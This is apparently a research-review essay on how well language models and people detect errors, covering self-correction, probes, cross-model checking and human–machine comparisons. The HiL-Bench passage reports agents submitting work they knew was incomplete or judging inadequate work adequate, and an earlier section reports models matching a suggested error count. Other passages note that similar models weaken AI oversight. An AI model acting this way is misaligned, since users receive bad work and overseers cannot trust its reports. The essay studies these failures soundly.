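GPT-4o listed six errors when four were present. Scoring by these counts alone gives it a catch rate of 100% and a precision of 4 out of 6, or 67%. Only one of the listed errors was real, so its actual catch rate was 1 out of 4, or 25%, and its actual precision was 1 out of 6, or 17%. If it had been given the correct number and listed four errors, three of them imaginary, scoring by counts would have given it 100% on both measures.

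The same thing happened across the whole set. Yang compared requests that overstated the number of errors by two with requests that understated it by two, a difference of four. The GPT and Claude models changed their totals by 3.3 to 3.7 on average. The two Gemini models barely changed theirs, but they reported too few errors whichever number was in the request, so they may not be more independent.

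Telling a model how many errors to expect can also make it report fewer. GPT-5.4 reported about seven errors too many when it was given no number. When told a number that was two too high, it reported exactly that many. Given the correct number, its score based on the number of errors it reported rose from 0.58 to 0.99 out of 1, but its score for whether the errors it described matched the annotator's stayed at 0.20, so it had become no better at finding them.

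Yang's experiment cannot distinguish anchoring from sycophancy or plain obedience, but the distinction doesn't matter for measuring catch rates. Researchers should keep the expected number of errors out of the request and give credit only for errors that the model locates, as *FLAWS* does. Yang notes that the organisers of a 2024 contest on medical notes told GPT-4 that each note contained one error or none. An editor who asks a chatbot to "find the three mistakes" in a paragraph should also expect it to report three, even if the paragraph contains more or fewer.

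### People who say nothing

People let false premises pass as well. Many who know that the ark was Noah's still answer when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on it, and people often keep quiet about errors they have noticed. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines almost perfectly when alone, but gave a wrong answer about a third of the time after everyone else in the room had given it. Some said afterwards that they had known the group was wrong. But Asch's subjects faced a whole group and a model usually faces one user, so their error rate can't be compared with a model's. No study of false premises in this area gave people and models the same questions in the same conversation.

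The closest comparison tests whether models report findings that nobody asked about. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 short radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding. When asked for all significant findings, four models almost always reported the second one. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the second finding in 8% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. Narrowing the task was enough to make these models often omit the finding, even though the user had said nothing false that they would have had to contradict.

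Narrow tasks affect human experts in a similar way. Shin cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added. In another, eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had melanoma. The causes may differ, since a person has limited attention and a model processes the whole text. In a smaller test with 24 scenarios, Shin found that a second model call with an open question recovered every finding that the first had left out.

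## Whether models and people catch their own mistakes

A second look helped in Shin's test because the first question had been too narrow. It is less obvious why it should help a model that has simply made a mistake, since whatever caused the mistake may still be there when the model checks. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the right one first. One reason is that checking can be easier than solving. Someone who has solved an equation can put the solution back in and see whether the two sides match. Models also pick their words partly at random, so some mistakes happen by chance and a second attempt would avoid them.

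### What the early tests found

Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and answer again, with no hint about whether the first answer was right. On grade-school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. Llama 2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but they had used the answer key to stop the model as soon as it was right. With the same help, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, so it corrected about a third of its wrong answers.

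These falls don't show that GPT-4 couldn't notice its mistakes. If a model gets a share $a$ of the answers right at first, then repairs a share $r$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)\,r - a\,s$$

With $a$ at 95.5%, reviewing helps only if $r$ is more than 21 times $s$. GPT-4's fall to 89.0% means that it spoiled between 7% and 12% of its right answers, depending on how many wrong ones it repaired. It might have repaired all of them and still lost ground. So the experiment mostly reveals false alarms, which do a lot of damage when errors are rare. (It is also a small experiment, because the researchers tested GPT-4 on only 200 of these problems.)

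Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested finding mistakes separately from correcting them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by Google's PaLM 2 for tasks such as sorting words alphabetically. In one solution, the word "hypochlorite" drops out of the list at the fourth step. The models had to name the first wrong step or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, answering correctly 52.87% of the time. Human annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were, but the study has no accuracy score for them because their labels served as the answer key.

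When Tyen and colleagues told models where the mistake was, the models could usually use that information, and their results improved on all five tasks. This suggested that models failed to correct themselves mainly because they couldn't find their errors. GPT-4's ability to find errors varied widely between tasks. When it reasoned about each step separately, it was right 90.7% of the time on puzzles about people swapping objects and 10.3% of the time on puzzles about putting things in order. A small program trained on other tasks located mistakes better than a large model did when simply asked, so training could evidently improve this ability.

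The 2024 study by Kamoi and colleagues, who had experts label 900 model answers, offers an early hint that a model has particular trouble with its own errors. These are the catch rates for two of the models and for experts:

| Answers by | Task | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Writing maths problems | 59.5% | 35.9% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4 | Checking claims against evidence | 11.9% | 38.6% | 95.5% |
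| GPT-4 | Recognising unanswerable questions | 12.6% | 26.4% | 86.4% |
| Llama 2 | Writing maths problems | 86.9% | 72.7% | 96.7% |
| Llama 2 | Checking claims against evidence | 54.8% | 32.6% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | Recognising unanswerable questions | 62.1% | 13.3% | 100% |

On the last two tasks, the share of Llama 2's errors that GPT-4 caught was nearly five times the share it caught of GPT-4's errors. Claude caught a smaller share of Llama 2's errors than of GPT-4's, so Llama 2's errors can't simply have been easier to catch. The GPT-4 version that did the checking was slightly newer than the one that wrote the answers, but the two presumably shared many weaknesses.

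GPT-4 also had a strong bias against flagging errors. On the claims it had checked against evidence, its catch rate was 11.9% and its false alarm rate, judging from its precision, was only about 1%, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.1. The experts' figures give a $d'$ of about 3, though they come from just 35 answers. GPT-4 was therefore much less sensitive than the experts, but not as insensitive as its catch rate suggests.

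*Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification* (2024) describes a way for models to correct themselves without outside help. The model hides an important fact in the question, such as a number, and tries to work it out from its own answer. If the result differs from the hidden fact, there is a mistake somewhere. The check is a different calculation from the one that produced the answer, much like putting a solution back into an equation. The method was tested on short problems, averaging 52 words, with a number or a name as the answer, and it isn't clear how to apply it to an essay.

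These early failures seemed to support the view that models and people differ in kind, but all of the models tested are now obsolete. Later work has shown that some of the failures depended on where the error appeared, and developers have changed how they train models to reason.

### The same error in someone else's text

A model that leaves its own error uncorrected may lack the knowledge to recognise it, or may have that knowledge and fail to use it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) distinguished these cases by putting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. If a user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3, a model will correct the user. When Tsui instead started the model's reply with "The answer is 3" and let it continue, the model stopped there without correcting the error.

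Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{share corrected in the model's own reply}}{\text{share corrected in the user's message}}$$

A blind spot of 0% means that the location of the error makes no difference, and 100% means that the model never recovers from errors in its own reply. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open non-reasoning models. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models that let a user write the beginning of a reply.

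Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With it, DeepSeek-V3 got 90.2% of the problems right, up from 56.7%, and almost matched the reasoning model R1, at 90.8%. The models evidently had most of the knowledge they needed. But every item in the test contains an error, so these figures don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer, which was the main danger in the experiments by Huang and colleagues.

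Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The example answers that developers use to train ordinary chat models contain almost no words such as "wait" or "hold on", because people prefer polished answers. In two large sets written by reasoning models, a typical answer contains 30 to 170 such words. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these sets, its blind spot on school mathematics fell from 97% to 35%, even though hardly any of the examples were mathematical. The model had apparently learned a habit of reconsidering rather than more mathematics.

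However, the models hadn't made the planted errors themselves, and the test changes both who seems to have made an error and where it appears. When the error is in the user's message, the model has yet to reply, but when it is in the model's own reply, that reply may already look finished. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

The blind spot also seems to matter much less for natural errors. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors. They still missed the rest, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to recognise them.

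This is a reason to expect less from the popular advice to have a model review its work in a new conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this on the grounds that the text will then look like someone else's, though it doesn't measure the blind spot directly. Starting a new conversation takes little effort and may well help with slips, but Tsui's figures for natural errors give no reason to expect it to catch most of them.

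A model's natural errors are also a selected group, since they are the ones it failed to avoid. A better model's errors are therefore likely to be harder to catch. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected more of their own errors than stronger ones did. It tested only three models, including the old GPT-3.5, but the result makes sense. A poor speller can fix many of his mistakes by rereading, but a good speller is likely to miss her few mistakes because she believes those spellings are correct.

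### Models trained to reconsider

Reasoning models learned to reconsider their work mainly from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes many attempts at a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. Training then makes the model more likely to write text like that in the successful attempts. If rechecking a calculation sometimes corrects a wrong answer, attempts that include rechecking will succeed more often, so the model will learn to do it more without anyone showing it how. Developers can then train other models on text that such a model has written. The reasoning models that Tsui tested had a small blind spot, and sometimes a negative one.

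Reflecting further after a first complete answer improves reasoning models' accuracy only slightly. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 solutions from each of eight models and found that this further reflection made up between 17% and 48% of their text. More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Overall accuracy rose by between 1.4 and 3.5 points.

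These figures are low partly because the first answers were so often right. If a model's first answer is right 75% of the time, a gain of 3 points means it repaired at least 12% of its wrong answers. Kang and colleagues also didn't count corrections that a model made before reaching its first answer, and most of the useful checking may happen then. Still, the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, when a sensible checker would do the opposite.

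Kang and colleagues also trained two ordinary models on solutions with different amounts of reflection. Training on more reflection raised scores by about 4 points, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. Better results after such training are therefore weak evidence of better self-checking. The same caution applies to *Reflective Recovery*, in which Chen and Gao (2026) trained models on parts of their own failed attempts and report that the models learned to recognise and correct mistakes as they worked.

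Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the working of four open reasoning models. Three were smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1. On school mathematics, these three gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though the working still contained the error and led to a wrong result. In one case the working arrived at $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. The three models openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, did so in 42.7% of cases on school mathematics and 81.9% on a harder set.

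Phan and colleagues found that the models still recovered on new, unpublished problems, which suggests that they had not memorised the answers. The models also recovered when the question was hidden and they had only the faulty working, so they probably had not ignored the working and solved the problem again. Phan and colleagues conclude that the models detect errors without mentioning them.

The models did much worse with their own errors. Phan and colleagues report that they recovered from faulty working in at most 1.9% of all runs, but most runs had no fault to recover from. Among the runs in which the working reached a wrong result, the final answer was right in 0% to 11%, depending on the model and the problems, which is still far below 55%. A model is better placed to recover from an error that someone else has written and that it would never write itself, such as 3 + 4 = 6, than from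 a mistake it has just made.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) examined 15,200 solutions by four small open models and concluded that the models' main problem was failing to notice errors as they wrote. When the researchers inserted a statement of low confidence into the working, the models tended to move away from wrong paths. This is consistent with Tyen and colleagues' work, but finding the error was not the only difficulty, because the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when shown where the error was.

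*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on partial solutions that ended either just before or just after an error. Giving the models the full correct solution made them much better at solving the problems and recovering from errors, but the paper found no evidence that it helped them tell which partial solutions contained an error. A student with an answer key can similarly write out a correct solution without knowing where their first attempt went wrong.

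All of these measurements come from open models, mostly small ones. Researchers can rarely repeat them on the strongest commercial models, because most companies don't let outsiders write part of a model's reply. The best current models may do considerably better.

### Signs of error inside the model

Researchers often read a model's internal state with a probe, a small program trained on the numbers the model computes as it writes. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) collected right and wrong answers from four small models and trained probes to tell them apart. Given one right and one wrong answer to trivia questions, a probe for one of the models, Mistral-7b-instruct, picked the right one about 85% of the time. When asked directly whether its answers were true, the model itself scored about 66%, or 74% with a more careful version of the method. The probes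 worked best on the numbers at the words that gave the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

Orgad and colleagues also had the models answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. This raised Mistral-7b-instruct's accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some questions it usually got wrong. The model had information that favoured the right answer even though it usually gave a wrong one.

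A probe that finds a sign of error doesn't show that the model uses it. The probe was trained on answers that people had already marked as right or wrong, and the model wasn't trained on those labels. Probes trained on one kind of task also worked poorly on others, so there is probably no single internal signal that appears whenever a model is wrong. Phan and colleagues provide better evidence that models can use such information. They measured the difference between a model's internal numbers when it recovered from a planted error and when there was no error. Adding this difference while the model was working made the models better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse.

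The probability a model gives to its answer is one simple internal sign of whether the answer is right. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared this probability with the confidence that 54 open models stated in words, using two-choice general knowledge questions in French that 181 people had answered in an earlier study. The models got 65.9% of the answers right, and their stated confidence averaged 85.9%. People got 72.2% right and were 79.3% confident on average.

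Overconfidence matters less for error detection than whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, people had been more confident in the right one about 71% of the time (counting ties as half). For models' stated confidence, the figure was about 57%, not much better than guessing. When Hou and colleagues used the models' internal probabilities instead, the figure was about 71% across the 48 models for which they could calculate it. The internal probabilities therefore separated right from wrong answers about as well as people's stated confidence did, but the models' stated confidence reflected little of that information.

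The gap was smaller in the nine largest models, at under 3 points, and could have been due to chance. Hou and colleagues tested no commercial models, so their result may not hold for the chatbots that most people use. A probability is also easier to interpret when there are two possible answers than when a model has written a 10-page proof.

Epistemic akrasia means holding a belief that goes against one's own assessment of the evidence. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) argues from findings like those above that language models can contain information about their errors, and sometimes act on it, even though their self-assessment can't draw on it. It presents them as an exception to philosophers' usual assumption that people are simply insensitive to errors that their self-assessment misses.

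A model can also notice a problem with its work and carry on regardless. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether AI agents ask for help when they need it. In its analysis of failures, Claude often recognised that it couldn't complete a task and submitted its work anyway. On database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro more often judged its work to be adequate despite evidence that it wasn't. The user receives bad work in both cases, but the model missed the problem only in the second.

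### How people monitor themselves

People are very good at catching some of their own mistakes. In experiments published in 1966, the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt had people press different keys in response to different signals as fast as they could. When they pressed the wrong key, they often corrected themselves without any feedback, and did so faster than they usually made a correct response. They knew which key was right but had moved too soon.

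In *A Neural System for Error Detection and Compensation* (1993), Gehring and colleagues measured brain activity when people made mistakes. Participants squeezed one of two handles depending on which letter they saw, while electrodes on their scalps recorded voltage. After an error, the voltage dipped, reaching its lowest point about a tenth of a second after the muscles began the wrong movement. Larger dips went with weaker wrong squeezes and more frequent corrections, so the signal seems to be related to correcting the error.

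This signal doesn't always make people aware of their errors either. In 2001 Sander Nieuwenhuis and colleagues asked people to look away from a light that suddenly appeared. People often glanced at the light first without realising, and the brain signal was about as large for these unnoticed errors as for the ones they reported. Some later studies found a weaker signal for unnoticed errors. Skilled typists showed a similar pattern in a 2010 experiment by Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump. A computer secretly added errors to the text on their screens and corrected some of their real ones. The typists mostly blamed themselves for the added errors and took credit for the corrections, but their fingers slowed only after real errors.

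So people, like models, can have information about an error that they don't report. The resemblance to Orgad's probes is loose, because a voltage on the scalp and a pattern in a model's activations may have nothing in common except what researchers can read from them.

Quick corrections depend on already knowing the right response, and people do much worse with longer work. Daneman and Stainton (1993) found that people proofreading essays caught fewer errors in their own writing than in someone else's, probably because writers remember what they meant to say and read that instead of what is on the page. This effect is the closest human counterpart to Tsui's blind spot, though the causes are probably different. A writer who puts an essay aside for a few weeks may forget some of the wording and read it more as a stranger would, while a model can read its own work that way immediately in a new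 conversation.

No study seems to have given people and models the same work to produce and then check. People clearly catch slips in simple actions quickly and effectively. There is much less reason to think they are better than a good reasoning model at catching their own false beliefs or faulty arguments, because the checker tends to find such mistakes convincing.

### Models that check other models

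If a model has trouble detecting its own errors, the natural remedy is to have another model check its work. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared how well small and leading models check proofs. The small models' catch rate was 13.3 percentage points lower on average, but their false alarm rate was only 1.1 points higher. In one failure, a small model repaired the proof with an argument it made up and never mentioned that the original was wrong, as sympathetic human readers also do.

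The researchers then searched for prompts that would make GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, find the errors in 140 faulty proofs. For all but 3 of the proofs, at least one of 12 prompts worked. This shows that the model could recognise nearly all of these errors, but not that it would be a good checker in practice. The researchers chose the prompts using the same 140 proofs, and another model, GPT-5 Mini, had supplied the answer key. Using 12 prompts also raises the risk of false alarms. If each prompt wrongly flagged 5% of correct proofs, independently of the others, together they would flag 46%.

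Using several models to check answers has limited benefit. Kamoi and colleagues found that a majority vote among different models didn't improve error detection. Huang and colleagues had three copies of a model debate each other's answers, which gave 83.0% accuracy after nine responses, while taking the most common of nine separate answers gave 88.2%. The copies had little new information to exchange, and the debate may have changed some right answers to wrong ones.

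Different models also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but larger and more accurate models shared many errors even across companies.

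Shared errors matter most when a checker solves the problem itself and flags any answer that differs from its own. Suppose the writer and the checker are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors were independent, and they gave the same wrong answer on a third of the questions they both got wrong, the checker would miss about 3% of the writer's errors. If the checker is wrong on half of the questions that the writer gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it misses 30%.

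Raw agreement can be misleading, because two very accurate models will agree on most questions just by being right. Goel and colleagues corrected for this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They used a measure of the form

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}$$

where $c_{\text{observed}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{expected}}$ is how often they would agree if they had the same accuracies but made their mistakes independently. They found that models' mistakes had become more alike as the models became more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers had allowed for how accurate those models were.

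Some of the similarity between models' mistakes may come from the tests. When an answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are marked as making the same mistake, and this happens more often with better models. The questions that capable models still get wrong may also have an especially tempting wrong answer, which people would tend to choose too. But these effects are unlikely to explain all of the similarity, since developers train their models on much of the same text and often on each other's output. A checker that runs the code, looks up the source or formalizes the proof in Lean avoids part of the problem, because it relies partly on evidence from outside the models.

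## Whether unequal catching shows a difference in kind

A simple calculation shows that two checkers who have the same ability in different amounts can catch very unequal shares of each other's mistakes. So even if people catch most of a model's mistakes and the model catches few of theirs, it doesn't follow that people have an ability the model lacks, which is the conclusion of the argument from absurd mistakes.

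### One ability in different amounts

Give each checker a number for skill, $s$, and each error a number for difficulty, $d$. Let the chance that the checker catches the error be

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s-d)}}$$

A checker whose skill equals the difficulty catches the error half the time. With 2 points more skill the chance is 88%, and with 2 points less it is 12%. (Psychologists score some tests with this formula, which they call the Rasch model.) Assume also that a writer's errors are as difficult to catch as the writer is skilled, because good writers avoid the easier ones. If the human has a skill of 2, these are the catch rates for models of different skill:

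| Model's skill | Share of the model's errors that the human catches | Share of the human's errors that the model catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 27% | 73% |
| 4 | 12% | 88% |

The figures reverse between the top and bottom rows, although the model has only gained more of the ability it already had. If the top row proved that people have a special ability, the same reasoning would show that models have one in the bottom row. A difference of degree could also explain a near-total failure, since a model 5 points below the human would catch fewer than 1% of the human's errors.

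The assumption about difficulty is crude, since skilled writers also make easy slips. If half of the human's errors had a difficulty of 0 instead of 2, the model with a skill of 0 would catch 50% of those and 12% of the rest, or 31% overall. The gap would be smaller but would remain. The formula also leaves out false alarms, so it can't predict real scores.

Teachers and students show the same imbalance. A French teacher finds nearly every mistake in a beginner's essay, but a beginner who reads the teacher's letters will probably miss a wrong subjunctive. The teacher was once a beginner too, and improved by learning more French. In chess, the imbalance between people and machines has reversed. Masters easily found the mistakes of early programs, and they now use programs to find their own.

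### What one scale cannot produce

If error-checking ability falls on a single scale, the more skilled checker has the better chance of catching any given error, easy or hard. The weaker one will still catch some errors that the stronger one misses, but only by luck. If people reliably do better on one type of error and a model reliably does better on another, a single scale cannot explain the difference.

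Two skill scores for each reader, one for arithmetic and one for idiom, can explain why a person and a model catch different errors. Suppose a document has equal numbers of errors in arithmetic and idiom, all with a difficulty of 2. The person has a skill of 4 in idiom and 0 in arithmetic, and the model has the reverse. Each catches 88% of the errors in its stronger area and 12% in its weaker one, so both catch 50% overall. Together they catch about 90%, if their misses are independent within each type.

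If people catch more of one type of error and language models catch more of another, that pattern shows that more than one ability is at work. It doesn't show a difference in kind, because two human specialists, such as a lawyer and an engineer checking the same building contract, produce it too, and either could have trained for the other's profession. A fair test would also need false alarm rates for each type of error, since the same pattern could arise if people and models differ in how readily they flag each type.

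The useful part of the argument from absurd mistakes is that models may catch subtle errors yet miss obvious ones. If one scale could describe a model's ability to detect errors, a model that catches subtle flaws in clinical trials should almost never miss a recommendation to put glue on pizza. If current models catch such flaws but miss such recommendations, one scale is not enough to describe them.

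Hou and colleagues found an even clearer reversal when they gave 54 open models text versions of 13 psychological tests. The models were right 75.0% of the time when repeating nine digits in order, compared with 32.7% for people. When repeating three digits backwards, the models were right 61.1% of the time, compared with 96.1% for people. However, the digits stayed in front of the models, while people had to remember them. The models could therefore copy the nine digits, so the reversal may come from the way the test was set up.

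### What would count as a difference in kind

If people and models differ in kind, the gap between them should remain in larger models and after different training, and the pattern of errors should remain when researchers change the task. A difference in mechanism could then explain why the gap persists.

An error's persistence in larger models is by itself weak evidence of a difference in kind, because developers change more than a model's size. Dentella and colleagues thought scaling alone was unlikely to fix the models' trouble with ungrammatical sentences. In another test by Hou and colleagues, models had to say whether each letter in a sequence matched the one two places earlier. They wrongly reported a match for 32.8% of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7.1% for people. Models with at least 27 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, also made this error more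 often than people.

Nearly all of these models answered without reasoning first. The three that did reason had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, yet they were the only ones that separated real matches from deceptive near-matches better than people did. Three models are a small sample, but the result suggests that training can bring models up to human performance on this task when greater size does not.

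A different mechanism doesn't show a difference in kind either, since two mechanisms can do the same job. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) give the example of a model that adds by a general method people don't use. They say the model can still add, and they call refusing to accept this "mechanistic chauvinism". To count as able to add, the model needs a method that works on new sums.

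They also consider the objection that models must match human thought because it is the only undisputed example of thinking in language. They reply that human abilities are a good starting point but shouldn't be built into the definition of what researchers are looking for. If detecting an error were defined as detecting it with a brain, no experiment could show a program doing it.

### Comparing people and machines fairly

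It is often hard to know, without trying, whether changing a task would remove a failure. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and child psychology. Competence is what a person, animal or machine knows, and performance is what it does with that knowledge under particular conditions. Babies, for example, know something about gravity, since they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one that is properly supported, but they still drop their toys because their hands are clumsy.

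Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim, sign language. He learned some signs but never mastered the grammar, which makes it more likely that he lacked the ability to learn a language and not just a suitable voice.

Firestone proposes giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or choosing different material for each. In one experiment, people saw images of meaningless noise that a recognition program had confidently labelled as everyday objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When they had to choose from the program's list of labels, people chose the program's label more often than chance would predict. The list had no label such as "a pattern of grey bars", so the program's answers were less strange than they looked.

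Another experiment found that people recognise a cropped picture until the crop reaches a critical size and then suddenly fail, while programs get worse gradually. But the researchers had chosen the crops to suit people. When another team chose crops to suit the programs, the programs also failed suddenly.

Error-checking experiments could follow the same rules, for example by letting both people and models search the web, or neither. Choosing suitable errors is harder, because *M-GATE* favours people and questions like the one about Moses might favour models. A fairer experiment would select errors that fool each group in the same way and give them all to both groups.

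Language models are sensitive to conditions that seem trivial to people. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as people, even on sentences with more nesting than people had seen. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of treating every such failure as a missing ability.

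People are often judged more leniently than machines. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated picture of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes two ways to remove this double standard in tests of grammar. When a slip has a cause unrelated to grammar, researchers can discount it for models as they do for people, or they can count it for both.

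Such allowances can turn into excuses, because a defender can blame any failure on the conditions. Millière and Rathkopf therefore require evidence that the extra demand lowers performance and is separate from the ability under test. The second condition can be hard to establish. Some models solved letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" but did worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy, while defenders replied that the scrambled version required counting, which models did badly without a program to help. People can disagree about how much counting is part of reasoning by analogy.

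Whether unequal catching shows a difference in kind depends on the purpose of the test. An editor needs a checker that reports errors, but a checker that reports none may still have noticed some. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that neither passing nor failing one test settles whether a capacity exists.

Some failures persist under careful testing. In a study that Firestone discusses, nine image-recognition networks performed at or barely above chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network still couldn't reliably beat chance after a million. Because the task was simple and people and networks had the same answer options, Firestone concludes that the difference is deep. But he limits this conclusion to the type of network tested, and a machine with a different design might not share its weakness.

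### When equal scores hide a difference

The calculation with skill scores shows that unequal catch rates don't prove a difference in kind, but people who believe in such a difference can reply that equal rates don't rule it out. For example, one program might check multiplication by working out each product, while another looks it up in a table that goes up to 100 times 100. If a test used only familiar products, those in the table, both programs would catch every error. But the second program couldn't tell whether an answer to 731 times 846 was right, and enlarging its table would only move the point at which it fails.

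This is a strong reply, and catch rates alone can't answer it. It helps to compare which errors two checkers miss, since checkers that use the same method should tend to find the same items hard. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, made this comparison for image recognition. If two checkers are right on shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the items and their mistakes are unrelated, they should both be right or both be wrong on a share

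$$c_{\text{expected}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

The formula for $\kappa$ that Goel and colleagues used for pairs of language models converts this into a measure of error consistency. Two checkers who are each right 60% of the time should agree on 52% of items by chance. If both are right on 90% of the easier half and 30% of the harder half, they agree on 70%, and $\kappa$ is about 0.38. If the half that is easy for one is hard for the other, they agree on only 34%, and $\kappa$ is about −0.38.

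Geirhos and colleagues used pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories, and networks classified the same pictures. These are some of the average values of $\kappa$:

| Pair | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.33 |
| A person and ResNet-50, a standard network | 0.07 |
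| A person and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain | 0.07 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.71 |

People largely had trouble with the same pictures as each other, but hardly at all with the same pictures as the networks. Networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs did not resemble people any more closely on these pictures. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and the networks very likely use different strategies.

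That conclusion doesn't mean that one of the checkers lacks an ability. Firestone describes earlier work in which networks learned to rely on shape after training on pictures with misleading textures. They had been able to use shape all along, but their usual training pictures hadn't required it. A high $\kappa$ wouldn't prove that two checkers use the same strategy either. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to two computer programs that sort a list by different methods and always produce the same result.

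These were image networks from 2020 and earlier, and their results may not carry over to language models. Xu and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini with the majority answer of a group of people. Both were right on 41.0% of items and both were wrong on 22.2%, from which $\kappa$ can be roughly calculated as 0.26. That isn't directly comparable with the figures for pictures, but it is no evidence that the model's errors were unrelated to people's.

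The lookup table example also needs a qualification, because a network can change its method as it trains, while a table works the same way however large it gets. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. The networks first memorised answers and later developed a general method. For a while the memorised answers interfered, so the networks still failed new sums after they had acquired the method. A researcher who tested them early would have seen what looked like a difference in kind, but more training removed it.

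### Knowledge that the model lacked

People sometimes catch a model's mistake because they know a fact that the model doesn't. This may explain a hopeful early result on human checking. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a chatbot answered difficult questions better than people or the chatbot alone. They suggested that careful questioning, such as asking the chatbot for specific facts, had helped.

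Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations. On the factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the chatbot's answer when they didn't.

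A person who answers the questions she knows and copies a chatbot's answers to the rest can score higher than either would alone, without finding a flaw in the chatbot's reasoning. Suppose she knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-choice questions. If she guesses the rest, she would get 47.5% right on average. The chatbot gets 60% right, including 60% of the questions she doesn't know. If she copies its answers to those, she gets 72% right (30% plus 60% of the remaining 70%).

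The number of messages is only indirect evidence of what people knew, because harder questions could lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern was also absent on questions about long reading passages, so the explanation probably doesn't cover the whole experiment.

Recchia and colleagues then ran a test in which prior knowledge would help less. They gave 192 people two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. People got 55% right unaided and 71% after talking to GPT-3.5, which got 75% right by itself. The pairs no longer did better than the model alone, as the explanation predicts.

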